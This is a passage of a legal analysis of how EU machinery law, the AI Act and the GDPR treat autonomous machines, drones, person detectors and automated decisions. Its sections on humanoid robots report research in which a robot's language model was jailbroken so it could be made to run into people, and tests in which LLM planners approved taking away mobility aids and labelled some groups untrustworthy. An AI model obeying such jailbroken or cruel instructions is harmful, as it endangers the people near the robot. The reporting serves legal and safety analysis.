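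The Regulation has a separate category for autonomous mobile machinery. This is mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. It must operate in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

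Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person watch it remotely and intermittently. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention, and it cannot run while the supervisory function is off. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order.

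This kind of supervisor has a much smaller role than the driver of a level 2 car, who must watch constantly. The Regulation requires a person to be available but does not rely on that person to prevent accidents. This is probably the better design, because people are poor at supervising machines that rarely fail. But it makes remote work clumsy, since a supervisor who sees a way around a blocked aisle cannot use the supervisory function to steer the robot that way and continue.

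### The move from the AI Act to machinery law

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws that is separate from the Machinery Regulation's own Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, alongside the product law. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, such as aircraft and cars, and the EU writes corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

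The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that it adopts itself and that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU recognises AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on the standards for the AI Act.

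The argument for the move is that manufacturers should have one set of rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects humans near a machine. Under the earlier arrangement, its manufacturer might have needed one conformity assessment under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. In principle, one assessment is now enough. Perlo, Robey and colleagues also wrote in *Embodied AI* (2025) that the overlap between the two laws "creates confusing and tangled requirements".

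Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the trade union confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Act did allow manufacturers to include its checks in their existing risk and quality management. Ståhl and Romani attribute the amendment to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and warn of a "two-year limbo" before the delegated acts apply. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, adds in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

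The Omnibus that moved machinery out of Section A also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products of this kind from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so the rules would not have reached machinery any earlier if it had stayed there. This weakens the complaint about delay. Workers will wait a year longer because of the postponement, and the move will add to that wait only if the Commission misses its deadline, which is a real possibility but has not happened yet.

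The worry about weaker protection is better founded. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows why. The Machinery Regulation as it stands does have some AI-specific obligations, including the notified body's check and the duty to record safety decisions, though Ståhl and Romani say it has none equivalent to the AI Act's. A forklift covered by those provisions would therefore be unlawful if it kept no record. But the Regulation requires those records only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks, and it gives neither the driver nor a safety representative a right to see them.

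The Omnibus also requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's design requirements and four further articles, all of which concern providers, but not Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. General workplace safety law still binds employers, but this AI-specific duty will no longer apply to this equipment unless somebody restores it. A single rulebook is a reasonable aim, and whether it lowers protection depends on a text the Commission has yet to adopt. EUROGIP, which is more favourable to the change, makes the same reservation.

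### Robots without a fixed purpose

Machinery law covers machines for "a specific application", which makes it hard to apply to humanoid robots. A company may sell the same robot for warehouse work this year and for care homes next year, with new skills added by download. Under the Regulation, a robot that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw already counts as machinery, so the manufacturer cannot avoid responsibility by selling it without that software. A skill the manufacturer did not foresee is harder to classify, and may be better treated as a modification after sale.

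The limit to a "defined task and movement space" causes more problems. It excludes almost nothing if "household chores" counts as a defined task, but if the manufacturer has to list each chore, the robot is no longer legally general-purpose. The manufacturer of a humanoid sold only for housework might argue that it is a household appliance and so outside the Regulation, though a walking machine as heavy as an adult is very different from an appliance such as a vacuum cleaner.

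Perlo and colleagues think that existing law is poorly suited to such machines. They define embodied AI as systems that learn through perception and action in the physical world, and they sort its risks into physical, informational, economic and social. As a physical risk, they cite research showing that an attacker can "jailbreak" the language model inside a commercially available four-legged robot by phrasing a request so that it bypasses the model's safeguards. The attacker might then make the robot run into people. As an informational risk, they point out that a robot with cameras, unlike a fixed security camera, can follow a person from room to room. Their main legal criticism is that rules for robots are written for machines that an inspector can test once, but a highly autonomous machine that keeps learning may behave differently after the test. They recommend mandatory testing and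 certification, clearer liability, and industry standards to use until legislation is updated.

The Machinery Regulation addresses part of this criticism. A manufacturer must assess hazards from the foreseeable evolution of a machine's behaviour, and must prevent changes during a learning phase that could lead to hazardous situations. It must also design control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Researchers have published jailbreaks of commercial robots, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such attacks are unforeseeable. But these provisions protect health and safety, leaving most of the informational, economic and social risks to other laws.

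*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) examines how a language model might fail as a robot's planner. In one common arrangement, engineers give the robot a fixed set of actions, such as "find an apple" and "go to the table", and the language model estimates how likely each action is to advance the task. The researchers used a framework of this kind to test several highly rated models for discrimination, with tasks that involved people of different races, genders, nationalities, religions and disabilities. The tasks covered how close a robot should stand to someone, what facial expression it should show, and how it should act in rescues and in the home. Models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people.

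A second set of tests assessed safety when users could phrase requests in any words they liked. The researchers included requests that no robot should carry out, and every model they tested failed. Models approved instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to commit sexual predation, as well as misstated instructions that could cause an accident. Azeem and colleagues also give the example of a wrongly worded instruction that contaminates food-processing machinery.

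These results come from written answers, not from robots moving among people, so they do not measure how often a finished product would hurt anyone. A separate controller might block the dangerous motion, and newer models may refuse more of these requests than the ones tested, which are more than two years old. The tests do show that a model can plan well enough for engineers to want it in a robot and still accept an instruction that a person would immediately recognise as cruel.

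Machinery law would treat the two sets of results differently. Taking away a person's wheelchair can injure them, and the manufacturer should plan for it because "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes uses outside the instructions that result from readily predictable behaviour. Labelling a person untrustworthy is not a hazard under the Regulation, which defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do address bias and fundamental rights, and the delegated acts must reflect the "relevant" requirements. However, they must do so in the form of "health and safety requirements", and it is doubtful how much of discrimination law will fit that description.

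It is also uncertain when outside assessment is required. If a language model only plans the robot's movements while a conventional scanner stops it near people, the model does not trigger assessment by a notified body. If the model's refusal of dangerous instructions is what keeps people safe, that refusal is arguably a safety function based on machine learning, which would fall within Part A on the wide reading of "self-evolving". Manufacturers would then have a reason not to describe refusals as a safety feature. The Commission could remove this bad incentive by issuing guidance that bases classification on the protection people actually depend on.

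Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show a general-purpose model to be safe in general, it may be appropriate to validate the robot only for particular operating conditions. A strict reading of "defined task and movement space" would require something close to this. Such validation would make a general-purpose robot much less appealing, but it would give an inspector specific conditions to test.

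### Safety standards for humanoids

Engineers usually look to standards for such details, but the standards for humanoids are not ready. One difficulty is that stopping a machine by cutting its power makes most machines safe, but a two-legged robot may fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The Regulation requires the control system to cut the energy supply to the motors after a normal stop, though it permits an operational stop with the power on if the system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. It also forbids emergency stops that create additional risks, but it does not specify how a robot should sit down when its battery fails.

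ISO 25785-1, a planned international standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, is meant to address problems of this kind. Le Fil Robotique reported on a guide that reviewed five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published yet. Manufacturers may still sell humanoids from January 2027, but they will have to argue from the Regulation's general wording that a robot is safe.

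A lack of harmonised standards is also one of the grounds on which the Commission can place a category in Part A. The Commission could therefore require a notified body to assess every humanoid that works near people, even if its safety functions use no machine learning, and return the category to Part B once good standards exist. It would first have to establish a serious inherent risk, and few humanoids are yet at work to provide accident data. Even so, this rule would be better targeted than one that depends on whether a detector is "self-evolving", because a falling robot is dangerous however its software was developed.

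### Which law covers the drone and the doors?

In version 4 of the system in the public square, the software launches a drone without anyone's approval. The Machinery Regulation excludes means of transport by air, so the drone comes under EU aviation law, principally Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 and the drone rules made under it. EU law leaves police flights largely to national rules. None of this depends on who or what orders the launch, so moving from version 3 to version 4 does not change which product law covers the drone. The Machinery Regulation can still cover machinery mounted on an aircraft, but a pepper-gel sprayer would probably be excluded as a weapon or police equipment. The Regulation also covers a docking station with a motorised lid, unless the manufacturer designed it specially for the police.

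The European Union treated AI in aviation more loosely than AI in machinery when it adopted the Omnibus. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it next writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components, but has no deadline for doing so.

The powered doors in version 5 are machinery because they have a motor and a moving part, and the definition includes assemblies that work only once installed in a building. Where more specific EU legislation, such as the rules on construction products, covers a risk, it takes precedence for that risk. The manufacturer must prevent the doors from crushing anyone or moving unexpectedly, and ensure that a power cut does not create a hazard. It should also consider the danger to a person shut in with a gunman. But a door can meet all these requirements and still confine someone who has done nothing wrong. An electromagnetic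 lock, which holds a closed door shut without any moving part, does not seem to meet the definition of machinery, although it confines people as effectively as a motorised bolt.

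## Does the EU AI Act separate systems that watch from systems that act?

Machinery law covers products with a moving part, whereas the EU AI Act covers systems that infer, so it can apply to software that moves nothing. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and the only condition on them is that they "can influence physical or virtual environments". A command that starts a drone's motors meets this condition, and so does a gunshot alert on an operator's screen, because the operator may send officers to the scene.

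The definition therefore does not use the line that Calo drew between presenting information and directly changing the environment. Recital 12 does exclude simple automation, meaning systems that operate automatically by following rules defined only by people. The Act therefore covers a neural network that labels sounds but not an ordinary automatic door, which moves when someone approaches without inferring anything in this sense.

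In the public square, version 1 only records and is probably not an AI system. Version 2 is one if its software has learned from data how to recognise a gunshot, and every later version contains the same software. The Act's basic definition therefore separates systems that only record from those that interpret, but it does not put systems that also act in a further category.

Counting as an AI system brings few duties by itself. The heavier consequences come from the Act's bans and its high-risk category. A system can be high-risk either as part of a regulated product or because of its use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes with many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably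 start from the guidelines.

### AI in regulated products

To be high-risk by the product route, an AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment. These laws cover products such as lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, pressure equipment and radio equipment. Machinery, cars and aircraft are in Section B of the annex. The same test decides what is high-risk there, but the duties come through the product law.

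The Digital Omnibus amended the EU AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under the amended definition, an AI component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would put either at risk. Providers largely control the intended purpose, but they have less control over the effects of a failure, which depend on the system's architecture and what happens when it breaks. A company may market a lift's door software as a way to improve efficiency, but the software is still a safety component if a fault could close the doors on someone.

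The European Commission counts watching for danger as a safety function. Its list of safety functions includes detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, and using sensors to supervise another safety system. A program that does one of these things qualifies even if it only lights a warning lamp, because people rely on it to notice the danger. Machinery law is strict about person detectors for the same reason. Software that also stops the machine has a safety function too, but its monitoring would qualify without the stop.

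Automation alone does not make an AI system a safety component. Article 6(1a), which the Omnibus added, excludes AI systems that serve solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. However, it does not mention property, which the definition of a safety component also covers. For example, AI that automates a boiler could let the pipes freeze and burst in an empty house. The definition seems to include that system, but Article 6(1a) may exclude it.

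The European Commission's draft would treat two heating programs differently. A program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance would be a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, even though its purpose, saving energy, is not a safety function. A program that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule would not be one, because a fault would only leave people cold or raise their bills. Both programs control a heating system without anyone approving each step, so neither actuation nor autonomy explains the different result.

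The European Commission's farming examples classify AI by the danger its failure poses to people rather than by whether it acts. AI on a drone or robot that forecasts crop yields is outside the definition of a safety component, and so is AI that optimises irrigation, though such a system may well open and close valves. AI that chooses where to spray chemicals such as pesticide may be inside the definition, because it could fail to account for people nearby. A footnote adds that even the forecasting system could qualify if its failure would endanger people, as it might if the same software also steered the drone.

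The hazard must be fairly concrete. The European Commission excludes theoretical failures, reputational harm, inconvenience and purely financial loss. It counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. Digital acts therefore matter under this test mainly when they lead to physical danger. For example, a payment system that empties someone's account by mistake would not usually be a safety component, however autonomously it acted.

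### Which products need an outside assessment

A safety component is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards. The European Commission still counts those products as requiring third-party assessment, reasoning that legislators have already singled them out for extra scrutiny. On this view, a manufacturer cannot change the category of its AI by choosing a different assessment procedure.

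Conversely, having a high-risk AI component does not in itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body, as the European Union made explicit in the Omnibus. But to assess its own product, a manufacturer must apply standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to an update to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). If the others are late, manufacturers that had planned to assess their own products will need a notified body.

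Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This matters for wireless sensors and locks. The European Commission mentions smart door locks as household devices whose AI may be a safety component, especially where children or vulnerable people will foreseeably use them. It also notes that the radio equipment directive lets manufacturers assess safety themselves, even if they don't apply harmonised standards. If no other law in Annex I covers the lock, its AI seems not to meet the condition of requiring outside assessment, although a fault could trap a child in a room.

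Medical software gives the opposite result. Software that interprets a patient's glucose readings to guide treatment is a medical device in class IIa or higher, and all of those classes require assessment by a notified body. If the software uses AI, it is therefore high-risk, even when it only displays advice. The product route can put a system that informs in a stricter category than one that locks a door because it builds on older product laws, whose assessment procedures reflect each industry's history as well as each device's danger.

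### The list of high-risk uses

Much of the software that watches or judges people is not part of any regulated product, but it can still be high-risk under Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count, though the Commission can amend the list. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Each of these can determine what happens to a person without physically moving anything.

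Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A system with several purposes is high-risk if any one of them is a listed use. If a bank uses one AI system to score credit applicants and to calculate its own capital requirements, the system is high-risk even if credit scoring is the minor use.

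The European Commission takes the view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, because it cannot change the purpose or the area for which the provider designed the system. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk, so it would be odd if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that calculates how likely a young suspect in police custody is to reoffend. The software is high-risk even though officials consider the score alongside other information and make the final decision.

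This is almost the reverse of the approach to cars, where the legal category depends on whether someone has to keep watching. The difference is sensible because a driver can see the car leaving its lane and correct a steering fault by turning the wheel. An official who reads a risk score often has no independent sign that it is wrong, and the score may shape the official's decision. This reasoning is weaker for listed uses where a person could easily recognise a mistake, but the draft makes no exception for them.

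Human involvement can matter later, through the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider may treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system is meant to do one of four things:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned visa documents into text and putting them in fixed folders.
- Improve the result of a finished human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed document.
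- Detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- Prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim without evaluating the claim.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. The visa software loses the exemption if it labels a document "useful" or "less useful", because that judgement could affect the decision. A specific recommendation also counts as more than preparation. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify for the exemption, though the reviewer's role can help to show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory.

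A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict their behaviour is.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus shortened the registration form. National authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

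The exemption depends on how much a system influences a decision about someone, not on how much the system does. The visa software may be exempt even though it writes and moves files, which is a digital form of actuation. A program that only displays a ranking of the applicants would not be exempt. For uses that already affect people's rights, this seems a better test than whether the software can act. It is less suitable for systems that do something harmful without first making a decision about a particular person.

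### Cameras that identify people and microphones that hear gunshots

Some of the Act's strictest rules apply to systems that only sense. The European Commission's overview page lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Both bans have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may be able to identify people in real time to find missing persons and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes.

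The Act generally classes emotion recognition and remote biometric identification as high-risk where it does not ban them. Remote identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing biometric data such as their face or gait with a reference database. The European Commission justifies the strict treatment on the grounds that errors can discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and that feeling watched can discourage people from speaking freely or joining a protest. Feeling watched can have this effect even if the system never makes a mistake and the police never act on its results.

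Systems that recognise a face and then operate a door can receive lighter treatment. In one of the draft's examples, a scanner at the entrance to a power plant compares each arriving person with a database of people allowed inside. The European Commission does not consider this remote identification. The draft also excludes an automated border gate that checks a traveller's face against their passport photograph. If the same gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system. The gate opens and closes the same way in both cases, so only the additional search changes its category.

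The category also depends on which features the system uses to recognise someone. A fixed camera that recognised a fugitive by comparing their walk with a stored profile would be high-risk on this ground because it uses biometric data, but a drone that followed someone by their red scarf would not. The distinction has some merit, since a person can take off a scarf but cannot easily change how they walk. However, being followed by a drone may worry a person whichever feature it uses to recognise them.

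Gunshot detectors are generally outside Annex III because, the European Commission explains, they detect sounds and not people. The Commission takes the same view of software that detects weapons or abandoned parcels, and of software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone. The explanation is convincing for gunshot detectors that do not also analyse voices. A fighting stance is harder to separate from the person who adopts it, and an officer who receives the alert will look for that person.

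Automated number plate readers are also generally outside the high-risk category, on the ground that they focus on vehicles. This argument is weaker because the draft's own examples include plate readers that look for the car of a missing person or a suspect, where the vehicle is plainly a means of finding someone. The European Commission concedes that later use of the data can create a risk of excessive surveillance, for instance by revealing a person's travel patterns. If police then use AI to profile people from those patterns, the profiling system is high-risk under the law enforcement heading, but the plate reader that made the profiling possible stays outside the category.

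These examples show that the Act also imposes heavy duties on some systems that only watch. Even when a machine cannot identify anyone, other laws may cover the recording itself. But to determine its position under the AI Act, a city should first ask what its cameras infer about people, then what they are connected to.

### Is launching a drone emergency dispatch?

One listed use does refer to something that a system sets in motion. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls from people, dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for dispatching them, or sort patients in emergency healthcare. Because it includes dispatch, actuation might seem to be a trigger, and the drone in the public square is a useful test of that reading.

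The European Commission's examples of emergency-call software suggest that the Act does not separate systems that watch from systems that act. Both examples only give information to the call-taker, but the Commission classifies them differently. Software that listens to queued calls and flags those that sound life-threatening is high-risk, even though a human call-taker decides what to do. Software that transcribes a panicked caller and picks out keywords is not, because it does not evaluate or classify the call.

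The draft takes its definition of an emergency call from telecommunications law, which describes a communication between a user and an emergency answering point. A gunshot picked up by a microphone in the square is therefore not an emergency call. The European Commission separately considers systems that warn of an emergency when nobody has called. Such a system falls under point 5(d) only if its provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to dispatch emergency services. Version 2 detects the shot and alerts an operator, so it remains outside point 5(d).

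Version 3 proposes to launch a drone, and version 4 launches it without approval. In the draft's closest example, a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread is outside point 5(d) if it has no link to dispatch. It is high-risk if it automatically triggers the dispatch of responders or gives a "clear recommendation" on where to send staff. The European Commission puts the automatic trigger and the recommendation in the same sentence without distinguishing between them. By analogy, versions 3 and 4 should be in the same category, whichever category that is.

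It is less clear whether sending a drone counts as sending an emergency service. The police are such a service, and Member States decide which other organisations qualify. The drone belongs to the police and responds to an emergency, and American departments call their programmes "drone as first responder". If it carries a siren or pepper gel, like the drones at Deltona High School, it can also intervene when it arrives. On these facts, the software that launches the drone controls when and where part of a police response is sent.

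A drone that carries only a camera is a less clear case. European telecommunications law describes an emergency service as one that provides "immediate and rapid assistance", and a camera does not assist a wounded person. The draft gives the example of a system that gathers data from drones, rescue robots and human responders to show a commander where casualties are. That system falls within point 5(d) but is exempt, because it presents facts without setting priorities. This suggests that the European Commission sees camera drones mainly as a source of information for the people who decide how to respond.

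The better test is probably whether the police response depends on the launch. If the police always send a patrol car to a reported gunshot and the drone just arrives sooner, the software sets no priorities among emergencies, and a mistaken launch wastes some battery power. But if the police have one drone for several districts and wait for its pictures before sending officers, a false alarm in the square could delay help to someone elsewhere, which is the kind of harm point 5(d) is meant to prevent. The launch software should then be high-risk, whether or not an operator approves each flight.

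The provider of version 3 probably cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks, even though an operator approves the launch. The draft exempts a system that interprets weather data so that commanders can decide where to position firefighters in advance, but that system supplies background information before an emergency. Version 3 proposes a specific flight to a specific place, and the European Commission does not accept specific recommendations as preparation.

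This gives providers an incentive to remove the proposal. The screen could show a map, a location and the words "gunshot, 94% confidence", with a launch button beside them. Even if the operator pressed the button every time, the provider could describe the product as a detector that only informs. If the provider or the city has configured the detector and the launch software to work together, the Commission would assess them as one system, which should cover the most obvious cases. That rule will be harder to apply when a police department buys the two products separately and connects them itself.

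Version 5 also locks doors or blocks a person's path, which nothing in Annex III describes. The law enforcement uses listed there are assessing potential victims, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk of offending, and profiling. All of these involve judging people or evidence, not confining anyone. Door software can be a safety component, as in the lift example, but that depends on whether the doors might injure someone, not on whether the person should have been free to leave.

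| System in the square | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Records sound and video | Probably not an AI system |
| Detects a gunshot and alerts an operator | AI system, but not high-risk |
| Proposes a drone launch | High-risk if the launch counts as emergency dispatch |
| Launches the drone itself | Same as for a proposed launch |
| Also locks doors or blocks a path | No further listed use applies |
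| Records video and identifies faces live for the police | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

The Act's treatment of the locked doors is hard to justify, because confinement interferes with a person's liberty at least as directly as many of the listed uses do. The Commission could fill the gap under Article 7, which allows it to add uses in the eight existing areas, including law enforcement, if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Until it does, the limits on automatic confinement have to come from other law.

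### When the rules apply

No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. The requirements for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one that August.

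The guidelines were also due by 2 February 2026, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports in its guide *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December the guidelines still appear to be a draft.

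The final text will need some changes because the draft came out before the Omnibus. The draft quotes the old definition of a safety component, although its explanation of a safety function closely matches the wording legislators later adopted. Its treatment of gunshot detectors and emergency dispatch is less certain because it rests on the Commission's reading of Annex III, not on wording the Omnibus confirmed.

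Systems already on the market get further time. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If version 3 is high-risk and a police force buys it in November 2027, the provider and the police could have until August 2030 to comply, as long as the design stays essentially the same.

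## Does data protection law depend on what a system does with the data?

A camera that only records is probably not an AI system, but data protection law covers it as soon as it films someone recognisable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and processing includes collecting it. Article 22 adds rules for important decisions that software makes about people on its own. Neither the general rules nor Article 22 depends on whether the system can move, lock or pay for anything.

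### Duties that begin with collection

Data protection law can apply even to a camera that only records. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose house had been attacked repeatedly, installed a camera that filmed the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. It stored the footage on a hard disk and had no monitor, so nobody could watch live. After someone broke a window, the recording led the police to two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that the exemption for purely personal or household activity does not cover a camera that films public space. Ryneš may have had good reasons to film, but he needed a justification that the law recognised.

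Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is the "controller" and needs one of six legal grounds. A city can't ask everyone who crosses a square for consent, so it would normally argue that the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in EU or national law. The city must also specify its purposes, collect no more data than they require, delete what it no longer needs and tell people about the cameras. Before starting large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which sets out why the monitoring is necessary, what risks it poses and how the city will limit them. If a high risk remains, the city must consult the data protection regulator before the monitoring starts.

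Actuation matters indirectly under purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data in ways incompatible with the original purpose. Suppose the city films the square in order to respond to violence, and later connects the cameras to barriers that keep out people with unpaid fines. It needs a new justification because the purpose has changed, and it would also need one if a clerk used the footage to send them reminders. If the city instead connected the cameras to a drone that carries bandages to the wounded, the purpose might well be the same. The city would still have to review its impact assessment, because a drone brings new risks.

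The rules can also become stricter without any new equipment. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless a listed exception applies. A controller that starts running face recognition on ordinary footage therefore needs one of those exceptions, even if the system takes no action when it finds a match.

### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 applies under three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

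When those conditions are met, the GDPR allows the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

A delivery robot that brakes for a pedestrian may process images of an identifiable person, and nobody approves the braking. But Article 22 does not apply, because the braking does not significantly affect the pedestrian, as a refused loan affects an applicant. The distinction is harder to draw if the robot fails to brake, because a broken leg affects someone more than most refused loans do. Still, it would be odd to call the collision a decision about the pedestrian, and a right to contest it would do little to help the injured person. Product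 safety and liability law are better suited to that case.

Software agents show the same pattern. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR among the rules that apply to a recruitment agent when it screens and ranks applicants. For an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments, they list only the GDPR's general application to employee and supplier data. The recruitment agent can harm an applicant by ranking them last, even though it doesn't move money as the invoice agent does.

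### The credit score that counted as a decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its business partners, who made the decisions.

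This defence depends on the distinction between informing and acting that Calo used to define robots. The Court rejected the defence. It read "decision" broadly, because a recital allows a decision to include a "measure", and held that the result of a credit calculation could qualify. The second condition was easily met, since scoring is a form of profiling and software produced the score. The third depended on how lenders used the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court concluded that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision that significantly affects the person.

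The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under these rules, and the bank generally could not explain it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Two companies could then avoid the rules by dividing the work between them. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, and it is relevant well beyond credit. For example, one company could sell software that rates visitors as suspicious while another operates the gate that turns them away.

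A drawback of this approach is that SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use the score, which it does not control. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. If lenders gave the same score little weight, it presumably would not count as one. This test's results are harder to predict than those of a test based on intended purpose, but the test is also harder to evade by careful wording. That seems a fair trade-off when makers insist that their systems only provide information.

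The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a controller breaches it even if the person never complains. The Court didn't decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The referring court seriously doubted it, because the statute regulated the use of a score and not its creation.

### What the person can ask to know

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, addressed how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

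The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could use neither. It may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

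The operator of a system that acts on what its sensors detect therefore has to keep usable records. For example, a shop's gate might stay shut when its cameras classify a visitor as a likely thief. If the refusal is serious enough for Article 22 to apply, the shop would have to explain which observations led to the refusal. That would be difficult if a neural network mapped camera images directly to gate movements, but the Court held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain.

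### Police, British and Californian rules

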